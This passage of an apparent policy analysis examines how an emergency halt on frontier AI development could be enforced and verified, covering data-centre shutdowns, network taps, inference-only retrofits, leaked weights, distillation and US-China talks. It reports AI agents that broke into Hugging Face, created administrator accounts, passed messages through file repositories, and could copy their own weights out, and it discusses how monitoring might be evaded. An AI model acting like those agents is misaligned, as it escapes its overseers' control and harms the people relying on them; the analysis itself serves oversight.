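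A leader that expected a competitor to overtake it next month could abuse the arrangement by declaring an emergency to freeze its lead, and critics who already suspect the safety campaign of regulatory capture would suspect this motive behind any declaration. An independent examination of the company's evidence would deter such abuse, especially with penalties for declarations made in bad faith. Requiring the company to stay stopped for as long as everyone else would not, since a leader in this position wants a freeze. But the examination should come after the first short order. If officials insisted on certainty before extending the stop to rivals, the first company would have to wait while those rivals kept working, and it would know this when deciding whether to stop.

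## Carrying out the stop in the data centres

Once a company or a government has ordered a halt, people have to identify the data centres it covers, end the training runs there, and end the research that AI agents are doing. Then somebody has to confirm that both have stopped, and keep checking for as long as the halt lasts. These checks are easy to neglect in an emergency, but developers who suspect each other of carrying on in secret won't stay stopped for long. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) says that enforcement without verification invites covert circumvention.

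### From the order to idle chips

A company can find its own sites from its records, including any chips it rents from others. A government can start by looking for the largest sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, measures sites in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. Sites with more than 100,000 are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as 10,000. It is unclear whether they can find sites with 1,000, and finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The sites that matter most are the easiest to find, because frontier development needs thousands of chips.

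Operators can end a training run quickly by cancelling the job, which leaves the chips idle. Developers regularly save copies of a half-trained model, called checkpoints, so they lose little by stopping and can resume later. This makes a halt easier to accept, but someone also has to make sure that nobody copies a checkpoint to another site and continues training there.

Automated research is harder to end because it can run in many small jobs alongside a company's ordinary services. For example, four days after OpenAI ended all work with the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in, it found one more version to shut down. OpenAI was looking for versions of a few known models, whereas a halt on automated research would cover every agent working on AI development, whichever model it used.

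### All computing power to customers

*How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published in August 2026, proposes the simplest way to end both kinds of work within one country. The government would require frontier developers to use all their computing power to serve outside customers and to leave idle whatever they couldn't sell. They would then have no chips for training, experiments or their own research agents.

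This avoids having to tell a research agent from a chatbot that explains a tax form. An inspector would mainly have to check who the customer is, which companies already track for billing. Nobody would have to measure a model's abilities or decide which research is safe. The AI Futures Project thinks that with harsh enough penalties, whistleblower protections and staff interviews might be enough to check compliance, though it would prefer auditors with the same access as privileged employees. Companies would also keep earning money, which gives them less reason to resist. For these reasons, the project thinks the rule needs little preparation.

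One of the two leaks the proposal identifies is that companies might generate training data before a halt and store it for later. Developers train models partly on text and worked solutions from other models, and producing these takes a lot of inference but no training. During the halt, a company could still get such data by having an outside firm generate it as a paying customer and then buying it back, or by keeping records of customers' work to train on. The project would forbid both, but that wouldn't affect data the company had stockpiled before the order arrived.

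Human researchers could also keep making inference more efficient during the halt. They would have a strong commercial reason to do so, because each improvement would let the same chips serve more customers. After the halt, those improvements would let the same chips run more AI researchers.

Neither leak would let a takeoff continue at full speed during the halt. A third route might let it continue if one developer could call itself a customer and hire a rival's agents to do its research. The ban on buying AI-generated data would therefore also have to cover code and experimental results.

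The rule would also hinder some safety research. One purpose of a halt is to give researchers time to make AI safer, and some of that work needs many chips. The AI Futures Project would like to set some chips aside for it, but most research mixes safety with capabilities, and a regulator would struggle to separate the two. The project therefore treats the rule as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

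### Which tools are ready

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list 35 capacities that governments might want for a halt. They rate 15 as high in technological readiness, meaning no technical hurdle remains. Another 12 are medium and need significant effort to put into practice, and 8 are low and have no working prototype.

The grades don't include times. The table sorts the main capacities by rough estimates of how long a determined government would need.

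| When | Capacities |
|---|---|
| Usable today | Tracking shipments of new chips; inspecting known data centres; switching off chips on site; limits on the computing power used in training; protected channels for whistleblowers; espionage; limits on the open release of models |
| Ready in months | Moving scattered chips into registered data centres; auditors inside every frontier developer; agreed capability levels that trigger a response; better protection for model weights; a legal definition of forbidden algorithm research |
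| Ready in years | Chips that report their location or enforce rules on their use; chips that can do inference but not train efficiently; reliable monitoring by software; automated auditors; models that run only on particular hardware |

The grades don't always match the time needed. Chips built only for inference have a medium grade, for example, but designing a new chip and installing it in large numbers takes years.

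One high grade may be too generous. It covers control at the level of the data centre, which includes switching chips off, limiting the connections between them, and working out from external measurements what they are doing. Switching chips off is easy, but working out what they are doing is still a research problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines six ways for states to check on each other. Three of them, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, could give some assurance with relatively little preparation. The other three are security features in the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around all three of these until engineers make substantial progress.

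A government could shut down its own developers' research with existing tools, but it couldn't yet prove to a rival that the chips still running were doing only harmless work.

### Why two rival powers need longer

If the United States ordered a halt at home, it could rely on courts, whistleblowers and auditors to catch a company that cheated. Neither the United States nor China could rely on these to catch the other's government cheating, because a state can order its companies to lie, silence their staff and tamper with monitoring equipment.

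In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic writes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. The chips have many other uses, and whoever continues in secret while others pause could take the lead. Anthropic also points out that the equipment and trust needed to verify earlier arms treaties took decades to build.

The comparison with silos is true of training runs but less true of the buildings, since a large data centre is at least as visible as a silo and an inspector can see whether it is drawing power. From outside, though, training a new model may look much like serving customers. The historical record is also a little less discouraging than "decades" suggests. The United States and the Soviet Union reached the START treaty on nuclear arms in 1991 after nine years of intermittent negotiation, according to Scher and colleagues, and carried out hundreds of inspections in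 its first few years. Baker and colleagues write that severe threats, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, have led to fairly quick cooperation between rivals. But even if an agreement took a tenth as long to negotiate as START, about eleven months, that would be a long time in a takeoff.

Two countries that hadn't prepared for a halt could still carry one out by switching off chips, though the AI Futures Project says each might have to shut down the large majority of its chips for a time. The MIRI draft likewise requires chips to be off if inspectors can't get enough assurance about what the chips are doing, and inspectors must keep verifying that they are off.

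A power cut is easy to check, but hospitals, banks, software companies and other customers that now depend on AI services would lose most of them. Leaders aware of this would hesitate to give the order and would be under pressure to lift it within days. Preparing for a halt would therefore also make the decision easier.

### Leaving inference running

The main alternative to switching chips off is inference-only retrofitting, which means altering existing data centres so that they can serve customers but can't train models efficiently. It relies on the fact that chips across many racks (cabinets of servers) have to keep exchanging proposed changes to the model's weights during training, while a rack running inference mostly takes in questions and sends out answers.

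According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, fast cables between racks carry about 400 gigabytes a second, while serving text to customers might need less than 100 kilobytes a second per rack. Sharing a 10-gigabyte update between chips would take a fortieth of a second on the fast cables and about 28 hours at 100 kilobytes a second. Frontier training needs at least thousands of such steps in sequence, and even a thousand would take more than three years at the slower speed.

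Training methods that communicate less would weaken this limit. The same analysis concludes that current prototypes would probably be ineffective by themselves, though stronger measures could hold back training for at least a year if governments started early enough. It estimates what could be installed securely with a year's notice:

| Measure | Feasible with a year's notice? |
|---|---|
| Removing the fast cables between racks | Yes |
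| Devices that limit the flow of data | Yes |
| Rerunning a sample of outputs to check them | Probably |
| Frequently wiping the chips' memory | Perhaps not |
| Accounting for nearly all the computing or memory in use | Probably, but nobody had demonstrated a robust version |

A later note added to the analysis gives a more optimistic estimate, with prototypes of some of the stronger measures expected within months. But that estimate doesn't cover a halt that starts during an intelligence explosion, as a standby halt might. In that case "all bets are off", because AI could quickly invent training methods that get around the limits.

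Automated research is an even more serious problem because it runs as inference, so a retrofit that only prevented training would not stop it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verifying that nobody is creating a new AI is much easier than verifying that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. In August 2025 they could treat this as a future concern because models didn't yet seem capable enough. A year later, AI was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision.

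The rule about outside customers doesn't solve this between rivals, since a government could set up a false customer. Inspectors would need to know what the chips are computing. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes doing this with network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a data cable. The company would keep the confidential traffic in the building, and the foreign inspectors would receive only a hash of each piece, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Inspectors would later choose some hashes at random, and the company would have to enter the matching records into an isolated set of computers, which would rerun the declared model and compare the results. Secret training or the use of an unapproved model would produce a mismatch.

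Random checks can work well even if inspectors test few jobs. If they test one job in a thousand, a cheater who runs 1,000 forbidden jobs has about a 63% chance of getting caught, and one who runs 5,000 has a 99% chance. These figures assume that every test of a forbidden job exposes it and that the cheater can't blame the result on a harmless fault. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch, because a cosmic ray can also change a result, and a treaty would soon collapse if every fault led to an accusation.

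In the working draft *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya aims for a system that countries could fit to existing chips in weeks or months, ideally for less than 1% of the cost of the chips. Guards or cameras would have to watch the equipment all the time. Cankaya lists several open questions, including whether the light signal in a fibre-optic cable stays strong enough after a tap splits it, and whether factories could make the devices quickly enough. The draft recommends starting with a pilot of an inference-only retrofit.

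Estimates for a complete system are longer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years, if they made a serious effort. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate that security features inside the chips, including ones that require a renewed licence, would take two to five years to develop to a standard that could withstand a competent state. Fitting them to existing chips might take another one to two years. Less secure versions could be ready in months.

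### Enforcement lag in four cases

The times in this table are estimates. They start when the order is given, so for two rival powers they leave out the negotiations.

| Case | Enforcement lag (estimate) | Basis | Service to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, by its own decision | 1 to 9 days | OpenAI's shutdown in July 2026 | Continues |
| One country | 3 days to 3 weeks | Fast compliance with the June directive, plus time for auditors to find remaining research work | Continues |
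| Two rival powers, unprepared | 10 to 40 days for large sites; about 4 months for small clusters | Deadlines discussed with MIRI's draft treaty | Mostly stops |
| Two rival powers, prepared | 3 days to 3 weeks | Assumes that taps, inspectors and an agreed list of sites are in place | Mostly continues |

The upper figure for one firm runs from 20 July, when OpenAI's staff understood what had happened, to the last shutdown on 29 July, so it includes some time for the decision. Anthropic considers a pause by a single developer "achievable immediately", which is reasonable for training runs but optimistic for research agents spread across a company.

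The lower figure for one country assumes that companies obey as quickly as Anthropic did in June. An order against automated research would take longer to carry out than the June directive, which only restricted access to two models. It would take longer still if the government had to choose and vet its auditors first. The AI Futures Project recommends vetting them now and deciding what they may see.

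The figures for two unprepared powers come from the MIRI draft, which gives countries 120 days to find and register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a declared site. Its commentary suggests a staged version, with 10 days for sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. Scher and colleagues set the lower limit at 16 because such a cluster, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about two years to finish a training run of the size they want to ban. Registering and moving small clusters can therefore wait a few months without much danger, unless someone links many of them together or finds a much more efficient way to train.

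The lag between rivals includes the time they take to check on each other, since each government may keep some of its own research running until it can see that the other has stopped. No pair of countries has tried anything like this, so the last row is the least certain of the four. That row also depends on how complete the preparation is. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, criticises the AI Futures Project's plan for a deal between the United States and China. The deal would need declarations and retrofits covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power. Many of the necessary systems don't exist, and each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration of what it owned.

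### The restart problem

A halt on research doesn't automatically stop factories from making chips or people from having ideas. When the halt ends, developers could have more chips and ideas than when it began, and progress could be faster than if they had never stopped. The AI Futures Project calls the unused computing power "dry tinder".

The growth model for a software-driven takeoff gives an idea of how much this could matter. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold in one. If a one-year halt began just as a company reached full automation, and its stock of chips grew at that rate during the halt, it could run 3.2 times as many AI researchers when it resumed. With λ, the effect of a larger workforce, at 1.40, software would improve five times as fast, and the nine doublings that took 17 months in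 the worked example would take less than three and a half months. With λ at 0.3, the extra chips would shorten the process by only about 30%. The danger of a restart therefore depends heavily on λ, whose value is not well known.

New ideas would add to this. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Human researchers would probably achieve less during a halt because they would lack chips for large experiments. If they kept up that pace for a year, they would complete about the first one and a half doublings before the AI researchers restarted.

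A government can reduce the problem by limiting how many chips and research advances accumulate. The MIRI draft would allow limits on yearly chip production to preserve breakout time, the time a determined group would need to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. It would also ban research into better training algorithms and more efficient chips. Getting rid of existing chips and the supply chain for new ones could lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues aren't convinced that this is worth losing the chips' other uses. A research ban would be hard to enforce and would restrict scientific freedom, so it suits a long moratorium better than a halt of a few weeks, when little would accumulate anyway.

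For a long-term agreement between the United States and China, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". As *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes it, either side could destroy the other's computing power if it were willing to lose its own. The threat is meant to deter a country from leaving the agreement and using all its chips for a takeoff. But the chips would still exist, and the threat would have to stay believable for years. Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a state has broken its promise but can't give it a reason to keep the promise as its leaders and relative power change.

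Ending the halt gradually would be less drastic. The AI Futures Project suggests that after a full pause, developers could be required to use 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave 5% for making AI more capable, a share the government could raise later if the safety research went well. If the stock of chips had grown 3.2-fold during the halt, 5% of the new stock would equal 16% of the old one.

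## When model weights have leaked or rivals are close behind

A halt stops only the developers that obey it. If a rival company, criminal group or foreign government outside the halt already has weights nearly as capable as theirs, it can continue the dangerous research.

Nobody can recall a leaked copy of the weights, and whoever holds one can improve the model with a small fraction of the computing power used in the original training run. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, built 10,750 training examples from them, and used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation. Even at 10,000 tokens each, the examples would total about 100 million tokens, while the original training of such a model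 uses trillions, so the extra training would have needed less than a thousandth of the computing power.

Training this light improves particular skills and wouldn't turn a weak model into a superhuman researcher. But a leaked frontier model could do much of the research on its own successor, as it already does for the company that built it.

### Four routes of spread

**Published weights.** Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, and the strongest of these open-weight models are Chinese. On 16 July 2026, the start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, it would fit in the memory of about 40 H100 chips, a cluster so small that inspectors would struggle to find it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to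 track. A halt can't reverse any of this, but it can stop companies from publishing stronger models and keep inspectors at the large sites needed to train a successor.

Even a ban on publishing stronger models would meet resistance. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) describes a July letter in defence of open weights, organised by Microsoft and signed by 235 companies, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The signers argue that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that outsiders can find and fix the flaws in open ones. These are good reasons to publish a model whose dangers people understand, but they are weaker for one that might later prove able to automate AI research, because nobody can withdraw a model once it is published.

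**Theft.** A thief could get a developer's best model, even an unreleased one. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from having security that could withstand a state. A halt would not bind a thief abroad, but some of the equipment used to enforce it would also make theft harder. For example, an inference-only retrofit might limit each rack to 100 kilobytes a second. A model the size of Kimi K3, about 2.8 terabytes, would then take almost 11 months to copy out through one rack, but only about three days through a hundred racks at once. An employee with access to the machines could also carry the file out on a few disks. The limits would therefore need to be combined with alarms and strict control over who can touch the hardware.

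In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers or its demonstrations of how to complete a task. This transfers some of the stronger model's ability without its weights leaving the owner. The Reuters investigation, which covered more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into industry, with software to automate it. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the developer still needs chips. It is legal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

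A halt would deprive distillers of the stronger models that would have come next, but they could still learn from the models already on sale and would keep the answers they had collected before the halt.

**Self-copying.** A model with access to its own weights might copy them to a computer outside the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face already had some of the skills this would take. A halt would be hard to enforce against an escaped copy, because its location might be unknown. Large models need dozens of chips with fast connections, so they would run very slowly on hijacked home computers. An escaped copy would probably depend on rented or stolen space in a data centre. Cloud companies could help by checking who is using large clusters and closing suspicious accounts quickly. This protection will weaken as smaller models become more capable.

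### How far behind the rivals are

Estimates of the lag behind the leading American models range from about four months to a year, largely because they measure different things. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) distinguishes a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now, from a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. News reports usually give the backward-looking gap, but a government planning a halt needs to know the forward-looking one.

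Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate measures the past lag between open and closed models, regardless of their country. Since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on an index that combines many benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months, or 7 points.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found a larger gap, also in May, judging the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 to be about eight months behind leading American models. Two of its nine benchmarks used questions that developers hadn't seen, which may explain part of the difference, since companies often tune their models to do well on public tests. The AI Futures Project's range for China's lag, four to eight months, covers both estimates.

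The lag also varies by skill. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model is six to seven months behind on cybersecurity tests. Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model on a hard mathematics benchmark, but scaling01 places it level with Anthropic's Fable 5 at writing the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. That skill is directly useful for AI research, so a rival's average score could understate how close it is to automating research.

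A follower that improves more slowly than the leader needs longer to reach the leader's current level than the leader took to get there from the follower's. On Epoch AI's index, the Chinese developers have improved more slowly than the fastest American one. scaling01 estimates gains of 13.8 points a year for Moonshot and 16.2 for Z.ai, also Chinese, against 25 for Anthropic. At those speeds, Moonshot would need about seven months to close a gap of 8 points and Z.ai about six, although the leader was at their level only four months ago.

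| What the estimate compares | Direction | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Best open models with best closed models, May 2026 | Backward | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 with leading American models, May 2026 | Backward | About 8 |
| Kimi K3 with American models, July 2026 | Backward | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| China with the United States, August 2026 | Backward | 4 to 8 |
| Chinese trends with the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Forward | 8.6 to 11 |
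| China with the United States, if the United States stopped | Forward, with less to copy | About 12 |

The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year doesn't contradict Epoch AI's four months. The project expects China to take longer to catch up than its present lag suggests, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and a halt would cut off the supply of new models and algorithms.

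The backward-looking figures all compare released models, which may understate the American lead. Anthropic's staff had some version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty. Both companies have since released stronger models. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said the gap could reach nine months as controls on chips and distillation tighten.

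### What a one-country halt gains

Suppose the United States stops and China doesn't. Once a Chinese developer reaches the level at which the American companies stopped, the US government has to restart or fall behind, and the AI Futures Project assumes that it would restart. A halt by the United States alone can therefore gain at most the time the Chinese developer needs to catch up. The government would probably restart earlier, since it wouldn't want to wait until its rival had caught up.

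The catch-up time is the gap divided by the rival's speed. If a share *s* of the rival's progress depends on the leader's models and ideas, and that help ends, the rival's speed falls to (1 − *s*) times what it was:

catch-up time = gap / (speed × (1 − *s*))

At Moonshot's speed of 13.8 points a year, closing an 8-point gap takes seven months if American help continues. Without that help, it takes nine months if a quarter of the progress depended on it, just under 12 if 40% did, and about 17 if 60% did. The AI Futures Project's one-year figure therefore corresponds to a share of around 40%, if seven months is the right starting point.

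Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much of their progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The next table uses the 40% figure and allows up to a month for a thief to get a stolen model running.

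| What happens | When the rival draws level |
|---|---|
| The rival keeps distilling American models | After 7 months |
| All American help ends when the halt begins | After about 12 months |
| American help ends, but the rival steals the weights 3 months into the halt | After 3 to 4 months |
| The rival stole the weights before the halt | Within a month |

If the leader stops releasing new models but keeps selling the old ones, American help to the rival continues. The rival can still distill the old models, which are months ahead of its own at the start of the halt. It runs out of abilities to copy only as it approaches the level of the best model on sale. It can't distill abilities that exist only in an unreleased research model, because it has never been able to query that model. To end the help as soon as the halt begins, the leader would have to detect and block bulk copying or withdraw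 its best models, and withdrawing them would also cut off ordinary customers.

Theft matters more than distillation in this example. Ending distillation and other help adds about five months, while a theft in the third month takes away eight or nine.

### Stolen weights without the chips

A halt might still help after a leak, because whoever gets the weights also needs chips to run them. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million AI researchers is based on using all of OpenAI's chips. A group with a thousandth as many chips could run 20,000 AI researchers, but would have very little computing power left for experiments.

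Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* supports this view, arguing that knowledge leaked from the leaders probably can't make up for having a tenth of their computing power. Even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leaders would keep advancing in the meantime. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes China's deficit in computing power as large and growing.

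The growth model for a software-driven takeoff can show how much a shortage of chips would slow a rival with the same software as the leader. Suppose the rival has a tenth of the leader's chips, so it can run a tenth as many AI researchers and a tenth as many experiments. If λ, the effect of a larger research effort, is 1.40, the rival's software improves a twenty-fifth as fast as the leader's would. Forethought's median values give labour and experiments equal weight and imply a λ of about 0.6 for the two together. The rival's software then improves about a quarter as fast, and the eightfold speed-up that Forethought expects at full automation becomes a twofold one, roughly what METR found at Anthropic in the autumn. Progress at that pace would be fast but not runaway, and it would come from a developer outside the halt.

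The argument from chips is therefore strong against a criminal gang or a small company, but much weaker against a state or a large developer. It also depends on how much computing power dangerous work requires, and that amount keeps falling.

In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on the index. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure it marks as speculative. Less than six months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scores 148 and took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The difference in score is well within the margin of error, so Moonshot came close to GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the computing power. Distillation may have contributed. Whether the reduction came from Moonshot's own ideas or from copying matters little for a halt, except that copying is easier to cut off.

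This is consistent with Epoch AI's argument that companies with few chips stay behind. They normally stay behind because the leaders keep advancing, but during a halt the leaders stop while the computing power needed to reach their level keeps falling. If it falls threefold each year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use, a rival with a tenth of the necessary chips would have enough after about 25 months. If AI researchers doubled software efficiency every 4.5 months, the starting pace in the worked example of a takeoff, the rival would have enough after about 15 months. A rival's shortage of chips can therefore protect a halt for a year or two, or for less time if the rival is also buying chips.

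For the same reason, a government that orders a halt at home has to keep restricting chips abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own. He was defending the administration's policy, but CNAS also sees China's deficit widening.

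### What the talks with China have produced

The catch-up time between the two countries wouldn't limit a halt that bound them both. Their governments have begun to talk about AI incidents but have announced nothing that would protect a halt from leaked weights.

American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

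On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Five days later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. China confirmed both the next day (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

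In November Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Reports of the meeting mention no agreement on securing weights, limiting distillation or halting development together. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the disputes over chips as unresolved. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

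The incident channel could be useful if a model copied itself to outside servers, because both governments would want to find the copy, and the country where it was running could shut it down. However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The channel would help much less with theft. A government that suspected the other of stealing a model would gain little by reporting the loss to the suspected thief, and might prefer not to reveal what it knew.

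### Securing the weights first

A government that plans to rely on a halt should first make sure developers have secured their weights. Developers would need to keep their strongest models on as few machines as possible, limit and monitor the data leaving those machines, and restrict which employees and AI agents can read the weights. Unreleased models need this protection most, and should also be easier to protect, because a research model can stay in one data centre, whereas a company that serves customers from many data centres has to keep copies of the weights in all of them.

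Blocking bulk distillation comes next, since it could add several months to the time a rival needs to catch up. It is less urgent than preventing theft because distillation transfers ability gradually rather than all at once. Chip restrictions have to be in place throughout to slow whatever a rival does with the models it already has.

Better protection for weights takes months to build, while a company can stop training in a day. If an emergency came before the protection was ready, stopping would still limit the damage, because the developer wouldn't be creating stronger models that could be stolen. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down while rapidly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead at superhuman levels of ability. A company that raced ahead with poor security might lose each new model to China soon after finishing it. But the larger lead depends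 on using the time to improve security. If a company stopped training and left its weights as exposed as before, thieves would have longer to steal a model that was still the best in the world.

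## Comparing the time needed with the time available

OpenAI's response in the summer of 2026 is the only reaction to dangerous AI behaviour with a full set of dates. The last related model was shut down 64 days after the agents first accessed the internet without authorisation, and for 55 of those days the staff didn't understand what was happening. They acted quickly once they did. According to OpenAI, in the first hours of 20 July responders disabled 311 file repositories that agents had used to pass messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

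That reaction covered one company and a few models. A national halt would also need a government decision and would have to reach every developer.

### Adding up the lags

The table combines dated cases with estimates. All figures are in days.

| Halt | Detection | Decision | Enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country, unprepared, fast law | 55 | 18 | 21 | 94 |
| One country, unprepared, slow law | 55 | 240 | 21 | 316 |
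| Two rival powers, unprepared | 55 | 330 | 40 | 425 |
| One country, prepared | 7 | 3 | 21 | 31 |
| Two rival powers, prepared | 7 | 14 | 21 | 42 |

In the unprepared cases, the detection time is how long detection took OpenAI. The decision times are based on the 2008 bank rescue for the fast law, Sarbanes-Oxley for the slow law, and a tenth of the time it took to negotiate the START treaty for the rival powers. The enforcement figures are the upper ends of estimates for large sites. If enforcement took only three days, a prepared national halt would take 13 days in total.

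The detection and decision times for prepared halts are untested assumptions. They depend on auditors reading each developer's figures and alerts every week, and on an official who already has the legal power to stop the work signing within three days. The decision time is two weeks when two governments must act.

An unprepared government could apply an existing law beyond its usual scope instead of passing a new one, as the United States did in June. That would be quicker, but the order might not last. The June directive ended after 18 days in what Bove (2026) calls a fragile truce (*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

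A decision may also never be made. OpenAI has promised to stop development if a model reaches "critical", the top risk level in its safety policy, and to resume only with stronger controls. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have reached that level. By then, nine days after its staff connected their agents to the attack, OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. A pledge like this needs a named person who must decide by a fixed date whether the level has been reached.

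Some delays come from rules that a government could change beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the example of the first US COVID vaccine. The drug regulator's advisers met almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A notice period that long would take up about half of a 31-day reaction.

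The next table compares the totals with four takeoff lengths. "Yes" means the halt takes effect in the first half of the takeoff. "Perhaps" means it takes effect in the second half, when it may no longer work.

| Halt | 10 days | 4 months | 17 months | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country, unprepared, fast law | No | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| One country, unprepared, slow law | No | No | Perhaps | Yes |
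| Two rival powers, unprepared | No | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| One country, prepared | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two rival powers, prepared | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Preparation doesn't change whether a halt can act in time if the takeoff lasts 10 days or six years. It matters a great deal if the takeoff lasts four months, and at 17 months it matters if Congress is slow or the halt has to cover two countries.

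### What three months of delay costs

A count of days doesn't show how much AI improves while people are reacting. In the worked example of a 17-month takeoff, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. Added up forever, the doublings fit into 4.5 / (1 − 0.76) = 18.75 months. If a reaction starts *t* months after full automation and lasts *L* months, the number of doublings that happen in the meantime is

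log(1 − L / (18.75 − t)) / log(0.76)

This formula depends on the reaction time as a share of the time left. A three-month reaction time is 16% of the time left at full automation but 63% at month 14.

| Reaction starts | Doublings during a 3-month reaction | Doublings during a 1-month reaction |
|---|---|---|
| At full automation | 0.6 (software 1.6 times as good) | 0.2 (1.1 times) |
| Month 5 | 0.9 (1.9 times) | 0.3 (1.2 times) |
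| Month 10 | 1.5 (2.9 times) | 0.4 (1.4 times) |
| Month 14 | 3.6 (12.5 times) | 0.9 (1.8 times) |

If a government starts to react at full automation and takes three months, AI progresses by about two thirds of a doubling in that time. If it starts at month 14, AI progresses by nearly four doublings in the same three months, and the company could then run about 12 times as many AI researchers on the same chips. To limit progress to two thirds of a doubling, a government that started at month 14 would have to finish in 23 days.

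When a government starts to react matters as much as how long its reaction takes. It could spend years cutting its reaction time from three months to one and lose the whole benefit by starting two months late.

The figures for month 14 are probably too high, because the model breaks down near its end. For a three-month reaction that starts at month 15¾, it gives an infinite number of doublings. Chan and colleagues note that this is impossible, since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Still, as long as progress is accelerating, a month's delay allows more doublings the later it comes. If progress were fast but steady, a month's delay would allow the same number whenever it came.

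The modelled takeoffs may also be too short, because Forethought assumes that nobody pauses to help people understand new developments, to check that the AI is safe or to assess legal risks. A real company would probably do some of this, at least early on, though competition would push it to do less.

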